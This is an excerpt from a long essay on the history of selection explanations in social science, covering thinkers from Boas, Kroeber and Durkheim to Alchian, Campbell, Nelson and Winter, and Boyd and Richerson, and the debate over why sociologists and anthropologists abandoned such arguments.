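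Boas added a second objection in a 1920 essay, which Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2015) republished with his other papers. The ladder's builders put modern Western Europe at the top and ranked everyone else by how closely they resembled it. If several kinds of civilization can be end points, they cannot all be ranked on a single line. Boas also showed how easily scholars can mistake a classification for a history. They had arranged decorative designs from the most lifelike to the most abstract and read the series as a sequence in time, but they could equally have read it in reverse.

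Boas's two objections defeat the stage theories of his time. A defender of stages can still claim that some developments need others first, as metal ploughs need smelting, but this gives no basis for ranking whole peoples or predicting that they will all take the same path.

They are much weaker objections to selection. Lewontin's three conditions do not require a ladder, and Boas's alternative, reconstructing how each custom reached each tribe, produces the kind of record that a selection explanation needs. He reported, for example, that a Zuñi woman had introduced the Badger clan to the pueblo of Laguna, and that her husband had brought Zuñi rituals and stories that flourished there. In 1924 Boas used a selection argument himself. Some theorists believed that the earliest families consisted of mothers, their brothers and their children, and that fathers only visited temporarily. Boas objected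 that among thinly scattered hunters, this arrangement would have "doomed to extinction all groups without brothers and adult sons".

### The heads of immigrants

Boas's most famous evidence came from a study for the US Immigration Commission. Between 1908 and 1910, he and 13 assistants measured the bodies of 17,821 European immigrants and their children in New York. They were mainly interested in the cephalic index, the width of the head as a percentage of its length. Anthropologists used it to classify races because they believed it hardly changed from one generation to the next.

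Boas found that the cephalic index changed in the American-born children of immigrants. East European Jews born in Europe had an average index of about 83, but those born in America averaged 81. Among Sicilians the index rose from about 78 to more than 80.

Selection was a serious rival explanation. Otto Ammon, the anthropologist who called war a blessing, had used it to explain why townspeople in Baden had differently shaped heads from country people. If round-headed Jewish children in New York died more often than others, the survivors would have longer heads on average, though no child's head had changed shape. Boas therefore compared children with their own parents, and American-born children with Europeans born in the year the children's mothers had emigrated, and the differences remained. Selection would also have had to favour longer heads among Jews and rounder ones among Sicilians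 in the same city. Boas thought such an explanation too intricate to be probable, but admitted that he could not identify the real cause.

Boas published 504 pages of raw data in 1928, and two teams later reanalysed them. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz concluded in 2002 that Boas was wrong. Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard, in *Heredity, Environment, and Cranial Form* (2003), concluded that he was largely right. They compared 7,602 children and young adults and found clear differences between the American-born and the European-born in the four largest groups. Among Jews, the average cephalic index was 82.9 for the American-born and 84.6 for the European-born. Among Sicilians, it was 80.3 and 79.0. The Poles showed no difference, and the samples of Scots and of Hungarians and Slovaks were too small to tell. Boas had also thought that the effect grew with the time since the mother's arrival. It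 did in some groups, but that time never accounted for more than 2% of the variation.

Sparks and Jantz correctly stressed that heads differed much more between families and ethnic groups than between birthplaces. European-born Bohemians and Sicilians were about seven points apart on the cephalic index, while moving to America changed no large group's average by as much as two. Sparks and Jantz also estimated the heritability of head width at 0.61, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about 61% of the variation in the sample. However, Gravlee, Bernard and Leonard pointed out in *Boas's Changes in Bodily Form* that a highly heritable trait can still change when conditions do. In their own analysis, the correlation between a child's index and the average of its parents' was 0.64 for children born in Europe and 0.43 for those born in America.

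The two teams disagreed more about what Boas had claimed than about the heads themselves. He had written that head measurements were "primarily dependent upon heredity", which fits both sets of results. A later genetic study, *Mapping genetic variants for cranial vault shape in humans*, still concludes that he probably underestimated the genetic contribution. The changes in head shape may have had ordinary causes. Jantz and Logan (2010), in *Why does head form change in children of immigrants?*, tested whether Jewish heads changed because mothers in America stopped cradling their infants, and whether Sicilian heads changed because the children grew poorly there. Boas had noticed the difference in how Jewish families bedded and swaddled their babies, but doubted it could explain the changes in other groups.

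The study undermined the use of skull shape as a fixed mark of race. Boas went further in 1910, writing that the "whole bodily and mental make-up of the immigrants may change". A two-point shift in a head measurement cannot support a conclusion about minds, and the study has no bearing on whether customs spread by selection.

Boas also challenged a more central part of the eugenic case, its use of birth rates. Recent immigrants came mostly from southern and eastern Europe, were poorer than earlier arrivals and had more children. He argued that poverty, not physical type, explained their large families. Their physical types would become more common in the United States, as eugenicists feared, and a statistician might conclude that selection was favouring those types. But the eugenicists' figures on birth rates could not show that inborn differences were responsible.

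### Kroeber and Durkheim on causes outside the body

Boas's student Alfred Kroeber made the most ambitious attempt to separate culture from biology. His 1917 essay "The Superorganic" took its title from Spencer's term but argued against the kind of theory Spencer had defended. Kroeber pointed out that birds acquired flight over a vast number of generations, as their forelimbs turned into wings, while people acquired it within his lifetime by building machines, with no change to their bodies. He also imagined raising ants and human babies without any contact with their elders. The ants would rebuild a complete ant society, but the children would have no language, fire, tools or religion.

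His argument depended on biologists' rejection of use-inheritance. As long as scientists believed in it, they could suppose, as Spencer did, that civilization gradually altered the bodies and brains of civilized people. If nothing that people learn passes to their children by heredity, civilization cannot change them in this way. Heredity also changes too slowly to explain why a country industrializes in two generations, so the explanation must lie in what people teach one another. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that Kroeber helped to establish a concept of culture that was independent of heredity, at a time when hereditarian ideas were gaining ground and anthropology was becoming a university subject. Kroeber saw that his profession was at stake, and wrote in 1916 that if nothing lay beyond the organic, "let us quit our false and vain business and turn biologists". Two years later,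 *The Possibility of a Social Psychology* listed culture as one of four equally real kinds of phenomena, along with matter, life and consciousness.

Kroeber's colleagues liked his conclusion better than his argument. Edward Sapir, in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917), expected many anthropologists to welcome an "anti-biological interpretation of culture". Alexander Goldenweiser objected that individuals make innovations and leave something of themselves in them. As Savage Minds' *responses to the superorganic* (2013) explains, he inferred that other kinds of causes can affect culture. Goldenweiser was right about this, but his point does not support the theory that Kroeber was attacking, because an inventor's temperament may affect what a society learns without changing its heredity.

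Kroeber's essay is a strong argument against explaining rapid social change by biological selection, but not against selection among customs, which Keller had separated from heredity two years earlier. Kroeber did identify a relevant difference between the two processes, since culture accumulates. Birds gave up a pair of limbs to gain wings, but people learned to fly without giving up any of theirs. A new custom therefore does not have to displace an old one, and anyone who explains the change by selection must show that the two compete for something, such as time, money or followers.

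The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had reached a similar position through different reasoning. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) he defined a social fact, such as a legal code or a currency, as a way of acting, thinking or feeling that exists outside any individual and constrains everyone. He held that the cause of a social fact must lie in earlier social facts, not in the minds of individuals.

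Durkheim applied the rule to suicide in 1897, when some writers thought that a tendency to suicide was partly racial. He could separate nationality from religion in Switzerland, because both its French and its German speakers included Catholics and Protestants. Catholic cantons of either language had fewer than 90 suicides a year per million people, while French-speaking Protestant cantons had about 450 and German-speaking ones about 290. Religion therefore mattered far more than supposed race, and Durkheim attributed the difference to how closely each church bound its members together. Because the comparison is between cantons, it cannot show that it was the Protestants who were killing themselves, but it is good evidence against the racial explanation.

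The rule excludes biological explanations of social differences but allows explanations based on competition, which Durkheim had used in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He argued there that as populations grow larger and denser, people in the same trade become rivals, and many specialize to survive. He cited Darwin's observation that different species can live side by side because they need different things. This is only partly a selection explanation, since most of Durkheim's specialists change their work rather than die out, but it shows that he thought the struggle for existence had a place in sociology.

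### Parsons on ends and norms

Talcott Parsons built these criticisms into a general theory. In 1932 he had broadened the label "social Darwinism" to cover any use of variation and selection in social science. *The Structure of Social Action* (1937) offered an alternative to such explanations. It opens with a question from the historian Crane Brinton, "Who now reads Spencer?" Parsons agreed with Brinton that Spencer's theory was dead and set out to explain why.

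Parsons's basic unit was the act, which has an actor, an end the actor pursues, and a situation. The situation includes means, which the actor can control, and conditions, which the actor cannot. Norms guide the choice of means. In the town of workshops, an owner might want to keep the business in the family. She can buy tools and train apprentices, but she cannot change the price of coal, and she may refuse to cheat her customers even when cheating would be profitable.

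In Parsons's view, Darwinian theories leave out most of this. If variations arise at random and the environment determines which survive, the environment alone fixes the result. The owner's purposes become either accidents or products of her surroundings, and her honesty plays no part in the explanation. But a theory that leaves out norms such as honesty cannot explain social order. People who cared only about success would use force and fraud whenever these worked, as the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651, but most people do not.

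This objection is sound against using selection to explain why a particular person acts as she does, but weaker against using it to explain why a practice is common. The owner's ends and norms explain why she chose method A, while the different numbers of successors explain why 60% of the town uses it. Norms can also vary. If honest workshops attract more apprentices, and the apprentices carry honesty into their own workshops, selection helps explain how the norm spread.

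Parsons later moved some way towards this position. In a 1964 article, "Evolutionary Universals in Society", he argued that bureaucracy, money and markets, and a few other institutions greatly increase a society's capacity to adapt. So his theory of action did not prevent him from explaining institutions by their advantages.

### Elster's missing mechanism

The appeal to advantages has its own problem. In 1949 the American sociologist Robert Merton discussed the rain ceremonies of the Hopi people of Arizona. The ceremonies do not bring rain, but they strengthen the group's solidarity by bringing its scattered members together for a common activity. Merton called such an unintended benefit a "latent function". Many readers took this benefit as the reason the ceremonies persist.

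The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued in a series of works from 1979 that this is usually a mistake. On his account, an effect explains a practice only under strict conditions. The effect must benefit some group, and the people involved must neither intend it nor recognize that the practice produces it. The effect must also keep the practice going by acting through the group. Social scientists often showed that a practice benefited a group and then assumed that the benefit kept the practice going. In the Hopi case, they would have to show that solidarity makes people more likely to hold the next ceremony, or that groups without ceremonies broke up.

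The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in Marxism, gave the best answer to this. He argued that we can know that one thing explains another before we know how. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still know that striking a match lights it. If institutions of a certain kind regularly appear where they would be useful and not elsewhere, their usefulness probably helps explain why they appear. Cohen is right in principle, but such a pattern can have other causes, and historians rarely have enough comparable cases to rule those out, so in practice Elster's demand is reasonable.

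Elster's rule counts against a great deal of functional explanation, including Kidd's account of religion. Kidd asserted that believing societies outlast others but traced no case in detail. Selection explanations can still satisfy the rule, because selection is one of the mechanisms through which a practice's effects can explain why it is common. If method A makes goods cheaper, cheap goods bring in customers, and busy workshops train more founders, then A's effect on prices explains why A is common. A defender of this explanation can use the rule to see what evidence to look for, namely evidence of each step.

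Elster also doubted that the mechanism works well enough in markets, because conditions often change before competition can eliminate the inefficient firms. In the town, A's share reaches about 69% after two generations. If the price of coal then changes and gives B the same advantage A had, A's share falls back to 60% and then to 50%. If the price keeps switching every two generations, neither method ever has much more than two-thirds of the workshops. An economist who assumed that nearly every surviving workshop used the best method would be badly wrong.

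A selection explanation of the changing shares would still be correct. Elster's argument therefore refutes the inference from survival to efficiency, which free-market economists have often drawn, but not the weaker claim that survival rates affect what is common. He added that selection preserves only changes that help immediately, while people can accept a loss now for a larger gain later. This difference matters most where someone can plan for the whole population, and least where many owners plan separately and nobody can foresee the combined result.

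### Giddens and people who know their history

Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, attacked evolutionary theories of society in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He argued that to count as evolutionary, a theory must have some real connection with biological evolution, describe a sequence of types of society, and identify a mechanism that moves societies from one type to the next throughout human history. Giddens denied that any such mechanism exists. The usual candidate is adaptation to the environment, but he thought writers used "adaptation" so loosely that it explained nothing. He also warned that evolutionary theorists tend to mistake a society's greater power for moral superiority.

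His deeper objection was that people understand a good deal about the society they live in, and what they know about the past changes what they do next. The first states arose among people who had never seen one, but the founders of later states had models to copy or avoid. After 1868, for example, Japan's new government sent officials to study Western countries, then modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and later on Prussia's. These changes could not be explained by a general law about how states develop, as if they repeated what had happened in Europe.

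The argument is convincing against a universal sequence of stages. Defenders of selection can answer that they need no such sequence, and that copying a successful navy is a form of inheritance. Selection can also act on variations that people produce deliberately. But the Japanese case does limit what selection can explain. Like the ten owners who learned method A, Japan changed without dying out or leaving more successors than its rivals. Its adoption of British naval organization may have involved selection among models of a navy, but not among states. As people foresee more accurately which institutions will succeed, the explanation depends more on their reasons and less on the failure of those who chose badly.

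### Fracchia and Lewontin on what there is to count

The broadest objection came from the historian Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, the biologist who had defined selection. In "Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), they rejected stage theories and argued that theories of cultural selection also fail.

Fracchia and Lewontin argued first that culture does not come in separate units that can be counted, so one cannot say that a variant has become more common. Catholicism, for example, includes beliefs, rituals, property, laws and a clergy, and each part gets its meaning from the others. They then argued that people do not inherit culture in the way they inherit genes. A child acquires a religion while growing up among relatives, teachers, priests and officials, who have different amounts of power over the child, and no general law describes what the child will take from each. Finally, they argued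 that models of cultural selection leave out institutions and coercion by treating a society as a collection of individuals who pick up traits. Spanish spread through the Americas partly because a colonial state governed, taught and punished in it. Fracchia and Lewontin thought that once historians have explained all this, calling the result "selection" adds nothing.

The British sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that explaining particular events is compatible with explaining by general principles, for cultures as for species. A biologist who wants to know why one finch has a thick beak still has to learn about particular islands, seeds and droughts, but can use the theory of selection to identify which facts matter. Similarly, colonial schools and courts help to explain why Spanish gained speakers faster than Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Keller had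 treated conquest as the main agent of selection among customs, so at least one selection theory includes coercion.

The objections about units and inheritance are also less damaging than they seem. Darwin knew nothing of genes and had a mistaken theory of heredity, yet he could explain adaptation because offspring resemble their parents. The correlations between the head measurements of parents and children in Boas's data can likewise be calculated without knowing what parents pass on. A selection explanation requires a measurable resemblance between earlier and later instances, but not indivisible units of culture or a universal law of inheritance.

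A selection explanation does need instances that researchers can count and follow over time, however, and critics of Fracchia and Lewontin have not fully answered them on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* finds few signs of agreement, after about a hundred years, on what evolves. Nettle (2017), in *Hanging On To The Edges*, remarked that journals of sociology, history and anthropology are not full of calculations of cultural fitness, though the idea had been around for some forty years. Researchers can trace workshops, newspapers, sects or speakers of a language in this way, but not "individualism" or "the Western spirit". Fracchia and Lewontin's argument is therefore strong against a selection theory of culture as a whole, but much weaker against an explanation of why one kind of firm or sect has outlasted another.

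## The view that selection explanations can be kept apart from the old politics

Defenders of selection since 1950 believe they can make the institutional claim about customs and organizations without the biological claim about people or the moral claim that winners deserve to win. Veblen and Keller had attempted something similar a generation or two earlier. The later defenders have mostly studied cases such as firms and sects, which can be counted and followed over time, so Fracchia and Lewontin's objections affect them least.

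### Travellers who choose at random

Economists usually explain what firms do by assuming that their owners maximize profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that this assumption gives an owner no guidance when the future is uncertain. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin, and the goal of maximizing profit does not determine which to choose. He proposed explaining firms by their results instead, since those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. A firm need not make the largest possible profit, because it only has to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian compared this to a race in which everyone loafs and the fastest runner still wins.

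Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. With 10,000 travellers and ten roads, about 1,000 take the road with fuel, and only they are still moving once the others run out. They were lucky, though an observer might praise their foresight. If somebody then moves the fuel to another road, the travellers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route. An economist who knows where the fuel is can predict all this without knowing any traveller's reasons.

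He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose that half of 100 firms employ six workers per machine and half employ four, so the average is five. Wages rise, and every owner tells a researcher that he has not changed his workforce. If the higher wages bankrupt 20 of the firms with six workers per machine and none of the others, the average among the survivors falls to 4.75. The economist's prediction that higher wages reduce the use of labour comes true, although no firm chose to employ fewer workers per machine.

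Both examples involve only culling, since no traveller or firm leaves successors. Alchian added inheritance in the form of imitation. Owners who cannot calculate the best policy instead copy the mark-ups, accounting ratios and advertising budgets of firms that have done well. Some copy badly and hit on something better by accident, which others then copy. Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

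He also warned against inferring skill from survival, using an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

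### Penrose's objections

The economist Edith Penrose replied in 1952. Her main complaint, quoted in Liberty Matters (2017), was that biological analogies suggest explanations that bypass "the conscious willed decisions of human beings". A firm grows because people in it look for profit, and she thought a theory that ignored this left out the main cause.

Alchian left owners' purposes out of the first version of his model to show that the result did not depend on them, not to deny that they exist, and he then put some of them back. Penrose's objection therefore fails against his explanation of which practices become common, but it is stronger on the question of where new practices come from. Selection can only work on methods that somebody has tried, as Alchian stressed, and his theory explains little about why an owner tries one method rather than another.

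Penrose also argued that if economists knew which firms would survive, they would know how to make a profit. Alchian replied, in Gojon's (2023) summary, that knowing the conditions for survival differs from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. An economist may know that high wages favour bakeries with few workers without knowing how to run one. This is a good answer, but it limits the theory to predictions about types of firm.

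Penrose's third objection was political. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* shows that commentators have largely ignored it. Penrose wrote that leaving firms to the laws of nature diverts attention from ethics and public policy and gives their growth "an aura of 'naturalness'". She cited Hofstadter's book for a remark, attributed to John D. Rockefeller but actually made by his son, that compared the growth of a large business to that of a prize rose, which requires sacrificing the buds around it. She granted that Alchian had avoided Spencer's crudities but thought the same basic objections applied.

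Alchian responded in 1953 that every reference to biology had been "merely expository". Penrose pointed out that he had promised his article would embody the principles of biological evolution and natural selection. She was right about the wording, but the argument requires only that firms differ and that losses force them to close. Alchian had also compared it to statistical mechanics in a footnote, since atoms obey physical laws without knowing them.

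Alchian's example also contains a better reply to the charge of naturalness than the one he gave, because somebody decides where to put the fuel. Governments also change what it takes to survive when they set taxes, wage laws and safety rules, and Alchian expected economists to predict the effects of such policies. His theory does not imply that the existing rules are natural. Levallois reports that Penrose later praised evolutionary thinking in economics and told Hodgson she had revised her opinion.

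### Variation, selection and retention

The American psychologist Donald Campbell extended the argument from firms to culture as a whole in a 1965 essay, "Variation and Selective Retention in Socio-Cultural Evolution". Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, trace much of the later research on cultural evolution to this essay. Campbell applied his formula of "blind variation and systematic selective retention" to trial-and-error learning as well as to species and customs.

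A decade later, Campbell (1975), in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, examined how well culture meets each requirement. He thought variation posed no problem, because people imitate imperfectly and try new things on purpose. Selection is easy to see in tools and weapons, since the physical world tests them and people can usually tell which works better. It is harder to see in moral rules or beliefs about gods. For these he relied on competition between groups, through conquest, conversion or borrowing from more prosperous neighbours. He acknowledged that borrowers may copy the wrong feature.

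Retention troubled Campbell more, because culture has nothing as exact as the copying of genes. But he thought it was enough that children absorb what their elders teach and groups punish deviation. He noted that such a system must preserve customs nobody understands, so it preserves useless customs along with useful ones.

Campbell's evidence for selection among whole social systems was convergence. Cities with stored food and a complex division of labour arose independently about half a dozen times, in places as far apart as Peru and China, and something similar arose twelve times among social insects. This suggests that large societies face common problems, but people might have reasoned their way to similar solutions without selection between groups. Campbell doubted that selection improves nations today, because there are so few of them, and each forms so much of the others' environment,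 that a change in one alters the conditions for all.

Campbell also discussed why social scientists had rejected evolutionary theory. By 1900, he wrote, belief in social evolution dominated sociology and anthropology and was shared by militarists and pacifists, capitalists and socialists. By 1930 it was "essentially extinguished". He called it a fad that declined along with the social Darwinists' claims about policy, and named Boas as a leader of the reaction. But he thought that most of the rejected theories had not involved selection. They had modelled society on a growing embryo or described stages without giving a mechanism. He named Keller as one of two exceptions.

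Blute (1979) concluded in *Sociocultural evolutionism* that evolutionary social science was "an untried theory". That description fits Spencer's general law and the stage theories that Boas attacked, but it is too strong for Darwin, Bagehot and Kidd, who offered selection explanations of competing groups, though without much evidence.

### Firms that learn and firms that cannot change

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that firms inherit routines, which are their regular ways of making a product, setting a price or deciding what to spend on research. Much of a routine consists of employees' practised skills, so it tends to persist. A firm keeps its routines while its profits are satisfactory and otherwise looks for better ones by experimenting or copying a rival. Profitable firms also expand, which gives their routines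 a larger share of the industry.

A routine can therefore spread without any firm closing. Suppose the town again has 50 workshops of each kind, all producing the same amount. Each A workshop then raises its output by 20%, and each B workshop cuts its output by 20%. There are still 50 of each, but the workshops using method A now make 60% of the goods.

Nelson and Winter barely mentioned Darwin. They called their theory Lamarckian because firms change in response to trouble and keep what they learn. In a computer simulation, firms following these rules produced figures for output, wages and capital similar to American data from 1909 to 1949. The conventional theory of profit-maximizing firms also fits those data, so the simulation shows only that search and selection could have produced them.

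The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman relied on selection more heavily. In "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977), they argued that organizations seldom succeed in changing their basic form because of internal politics, outsiders' expectations and money already spent on buildings and equipment, so new organizations replace old ones when conditions change. They borrowed the mathematics of specialists and generalists from the ecologist Richard Levins. A specialist restaurant with one dish may beat a generalist with a long menu while that dish is popular, but a lasting change of taste can ruin the specialist.

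Hannan and Freeman later studied the life spans of American national labour unions between 1836 and 1985. The rate at which unions disbanded fell as their number first grew, but rose with further growth once there were many. They attributed the fall to growing acceptance of unions and the rise to competition for members and money. They could count unions but did not measure acceptance directly, so their explanation of the fall is less secure than their explanation of the rise.

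### Conformity and competing groups

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson built mathematical models of how customs pass between people. In these models people may modify what they learn, prefer some customs to others, or copy whatever is common. A person without children can still pass on a custom. Selection also acts on customs. Richerson and Boyd explain that if people learn drink-driving from one another, the resulting deaths leave fewer drink-drivers for others to imitate.

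Conformity, or copying whatever is common, helps with a difficulty in Darwin's argument about tribes. In the earlier example, one tribe went from 80% to 77% loyal in a generation and the other from 20% to 16%, because selfish members of each had more children than loyal ones. Suppose the young then look at three people chosen at random from their tribe and adopt the majority's behaviour. The loyal share becomes about 87% in the first tribe and 7% in the second. The tribes now differ more than at the start, so competition between them can have a larger effect. But conformity also preserves selfishness where it is common, as in the second tribe.

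Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested the group-selection model in 1995. They used ethnographers' reports of how often warfare had destroyed groups in Highland New Guinea before contact with Europeans. At those rates, a new custom that helped its group would take about a thousand years to arise and become common. Richerson and Boyd think this pace is about right for the broad course of political history, since some five thousand years separated the first farming from the first city-states. They acknowledge that it is much too slow to explain the changes of the past five centuries, which must have had other causes.

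### Births and conversions in American churches

Wade Clark Roof and William McKinney (1987) separated selection from conversion in American religion by comparing the birth rates of religious groups and counting how many people each group gained and lost through switching. Richerson and Boyd used the results to explain why conservative Protestant churches had grown while liberal ones declined.

Among people under 45, those with no religion had little more than half the birth rate of conservative Protestants. The group with no religion gained more from people switching affiliation than any church did. Conservative churches gained only slightly this way, despite their energetic preaching. They grew mainly because their members had more children and most of those children stayed.

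Suppose religiously conservative and unaffiliated adults are equally numerous, and the conservatives have twice as many children. Two-thirds of the next generation then grow up in conservative homes. If a quarter of those children give up religion and nobody moves the other way, the two groups are equal in size again. Selection and conversion can therefore have opposite effects, so a researcher has to measure both.

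The size of the effect is uncertain. Richerson and Boyd cite a fuller 1991 analysis that found more modest growth in conservative churches. The birth rates also do not show that doctrine caused the larger families, since churches differ in their members' education and income. Boas had made the same point about immigrants. A church with larger families grows in either case if the children stay, but doctrine is responsible for that growth only if it affects family size.

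### Generalized Darwinism

Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen hold that all these theories are cases of a single theory, generalized Darwinism, which applies to any population whose members differ, compete for limited resources and pass on some of what helps them survive. They claim that variation, inheritance and selection literally occur among firms, without claiming that firms resemble organisms in detail. Researchers must then work out what varies and how it is passed on in each case. In their account, habits and routines are copied, while firms carry the routines and survive or fail partly because of them.

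The thesis is meant to exclude four parts of the older tradition. It does not rank races, because customs pass between people of any descent. It does not imply that progress is inevitable, because selection favours whatever succeeds under present conditions. It also does not reduce society to genes or imply that survivors deserve approval. Hodgson writes that he has no wish to rehabilitate any version of social Darwinism.

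Some critics of the general thesis use selection explanations themselves. Nelson objects to imposing terms such as "memes" and "replicators" on social science, because they distract researchers from how social change differs from biological change. Levallois recounts that Nelson wanted theorists to begin with the facts of economic change, while Hodgson and Knudsen wanted to derive testable hypotheses from a general theory. Nelson's caution seems sensible, because the general thesis is compatible with almost any account of how firms copy one another. The studies of unions and churches depend on counting births, deaths and conversions, and would be no weaker without the thesis.

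### Race and biology

None of these theories assumes inherited differences between races, and Richerson and Boyd's account of group selection even gives a reason to doubt them. They argue that the losers in small-scale warfare seldom all die. Survivors take refuge with relatives elsewhere, sometimes among the victors, and conform to their hosts' customs. Groups can therefore keep different customs even as intermarriage mixes their genes. Earlier advocates of race struggle, by contrast, had assumed that a victorious people replaces a defeated one.

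Some of the theories do bring biology back. Campbell described himself as broadly reductionist, though he held that there are social laws nobody can derive from physics. He thought natural selection had shaped the preferences people use to choose among customs. Richerson and Boyd add that culture can change genes. For instance, a larger share of adults can digest milk in societies with a long history of dairying. They also suspect that people evolved "tribal social instincts" because groups punished those too belligerent to co-operate.

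These are biological claims about people, but they mostly concern people in general, and the one about milk implies no ranking. Selection explanations in social science can also do without them. *Evolutionism and the future of the social sciences* (Blute, 2012) separates evolution through genes from evolution through social learning, and Alchian's explanation of firms and Hannan and Freeman's explanation of unions need only the second.

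### Progress

The theories do not depend on a belief in progress either. Campbell wrote that evolution produces "wisdom about past worlds", which may be useless or harmful once conditions change. He thought that almost every society had evolved military patriotism and that modern weapons had made it obsolete. Richerson and Boyd likewise deny that selection has any long-run goal.

Theorists are again tempted to rank peoples when they turn from churches and unions to the success of whole nations. Richerson and Boyd mention a common view that African economies have grown slowly because traditional loyalties are to small groups. They then suggest that the greatest handicap may be colonial borders and constitutions that do not fit local political traditions. They compare this with American Indian reservations, which do better economically when their constitutions match older forms of government.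 The second explanation does not rank peoples. However, the evidence for either explanation is much weaker than the evidence about churches, because nations are few and differ in many ways at once.

### Survival taken as proof of efficiency

Approval is the hardest of the four to keep out, and writers often introduce it with the word "efficient". Alchian argued that companies need only positive profits, earned against actual competitors, to survive, and he warned that the best of the methods people have tried may be far from the best possible. The online encyclopedia Econlib wrongly summarizes him as arguing that surviving companies are those whose managers "came close to maximizing profits". Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, notes that mainstream economists nevertheless value his article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximize.

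Alchian partly invited this reading by arguing that economists could keep most of their usual tools. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, explain that economists can model firms "as if" they were rational because markets favour the firms best suited to them. Such models may predict the effect of a tax well, but they do not show that the surviving firms are the best possible, and Elster's point about changing conditions counts against assuming that they are.

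An efficient firm does not necessarily benefit society. A workshop, for example, may survive competition because it cuts its costs by tipping waste into the river, even if that is not a result people wanted.

Campbell defended tradition with a similar inference. He told the American Psychological Association in 1975 that religious rules about duty, sex and selfishness might be "better tested" than psychologists' theories about how to live, because the rules had survived hundreds of generations. He asked his colleagues for "a grudging, skeptical respect" for them. The argument gives some reason to find out what a rule does before abolishing it. But by his own account a society keeps useless customs as well as useful ones, and a rule may have lasted because it served the priests who taught it.

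Richerson and Boyd separate a doctrine's success from its merit in their discussion of American churches. They call conservative doctrines "fitter" than liberal ones at present, meaning only that more people come to hold them. In the same passage they call religious fundamentalism hostile to freedom of conscience, and warn that liberal democracy could disappear if fundamentalists keep having large families while liberals have ever fewer children.

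## Why social scientists gave up selection arguments

Donald Campbell thought that belief in social evolution went from dominant to nearly extinct in sociology and anthropology between 1900 and 1930. There are three main explanations for the change. The first is that scholars rejected selection arguments out of revulsion at what people had used them to justify, above all war and Nazi racial policy. The second is that the science behind the arguments failed, since biologists gave up use-inheritance and for a time doubted natural selection as well. The third is that sociologists and anthropologists were setting up their own departments and needed a subject that biologists could not claim.

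| Explanation | When the break should come | What scholars should reject |
|---|---|---|
| Political revulsion | After 1914–18 or 1933–45 | Arguments for war, racial ranking and eugenics |
| Scientific failure | About 1890–1930 | Whatever biologists had come to doubt |
| Boundary-building | As each discipline won departments and posts | All borrowing from biology, whatever its politics |

Campbell's dates alone are not enough to choose between the three explanations, because a break in the 1920s would be consistent with all of them. What scholars rejected and what they kept is more informative.

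### The eclipse of Darwinism

Most biologists of the late nineteenth century accepted evolution, but many doubted that natural selection was its main cause. The English biologist Julian Huxley called the period around 1900 the "eclipse of Darwinism". Bowler's *Alternatives to Darwinism in the early twentieth century* describes the rival theories, including the inheritance of changes caused by use or disuse, variation steered by forces inside the organism, and evolution by sudden jumps.

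Bowler (2009), in *Evolution, Society, and Culture, 1875-1925*, argues that if scientists distrusted selection, it would be surprising for everyone else to have accepted it blindly. He adds that people easily mistook other theories for Darwin's, because a believer in use-inheritance could also praise competition as a spur to self-improvement. This describes Spencer well. Bowler's argument also means that social scientists had fewer selection arguments to give up than later critics supposed.

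The timing, though, is almost the opposite of what we would expect if the eclipse of Darwinism had caused the break. Kidd, Veblen and Keller published their theories between 1894 and 1915, when many biologists doubted selection. Biologists regained confidence in selection in the 1930s and 1940s as they combined it with genetics, while Parsons was trying to remove it from sociology.

Historians also disagree about the extent of the "eclipse of Darwinism." *Eclipsing the Eclipse?* criticizes Huxley's account, and later Bowler's, for defining "Darwinian" too narrowly. The criticism has some merit, since Darwin himself combined selection with use-inheritance. Under a strict enough definition, almost no social scientists had been Darwinians, so they could hardly have abandoned Darwinism.

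The loss of use-inheritance is a more likely explanation. August Weismann, the German biologist whose view Kidd accepted, argued from the 1880s that nothing the body acquires in life can alter the hereditary material. He cut off the tails of more than 20 generations of mice, and their offspring still grew tails. Defenders of use-inheritance objected that losing a tail is not the same as acquiring a habit, but the theory never fully recovered. Lester Ward, who saw what was at stake for reformers, asked why anyone should take such trouble to educate the young if nothing people achieved could pass to their descendants.

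Weismann's argument gave no reason to reject selection, and it had led Kidd and the eugenicists to rely on selection more heavily. But reformers who wanted lasting improvement without selective breeding now had to find it outside heredity, in what one generation teaches the next. The biology left social scientists to choose between these two approaches.

### Ideology and evidence

The American historian Carl Degler studied social scientists' shift from biology to culture in *In Search of Human Nature* (1991). *Domesticating Darwin*, a review in First Things, quotes him as writing that the "main impetus" for the shift was ideological, because social scientists wanted a social order in which race, sex and other inborn characteristics would not hold anyone back. According to Stanford University News Service's *Historian Degler examines nature versus nurture debate*, Degler himself had long believed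 that culture alone explained differences in behaviour between men and women, but his research for the book changed his mind.

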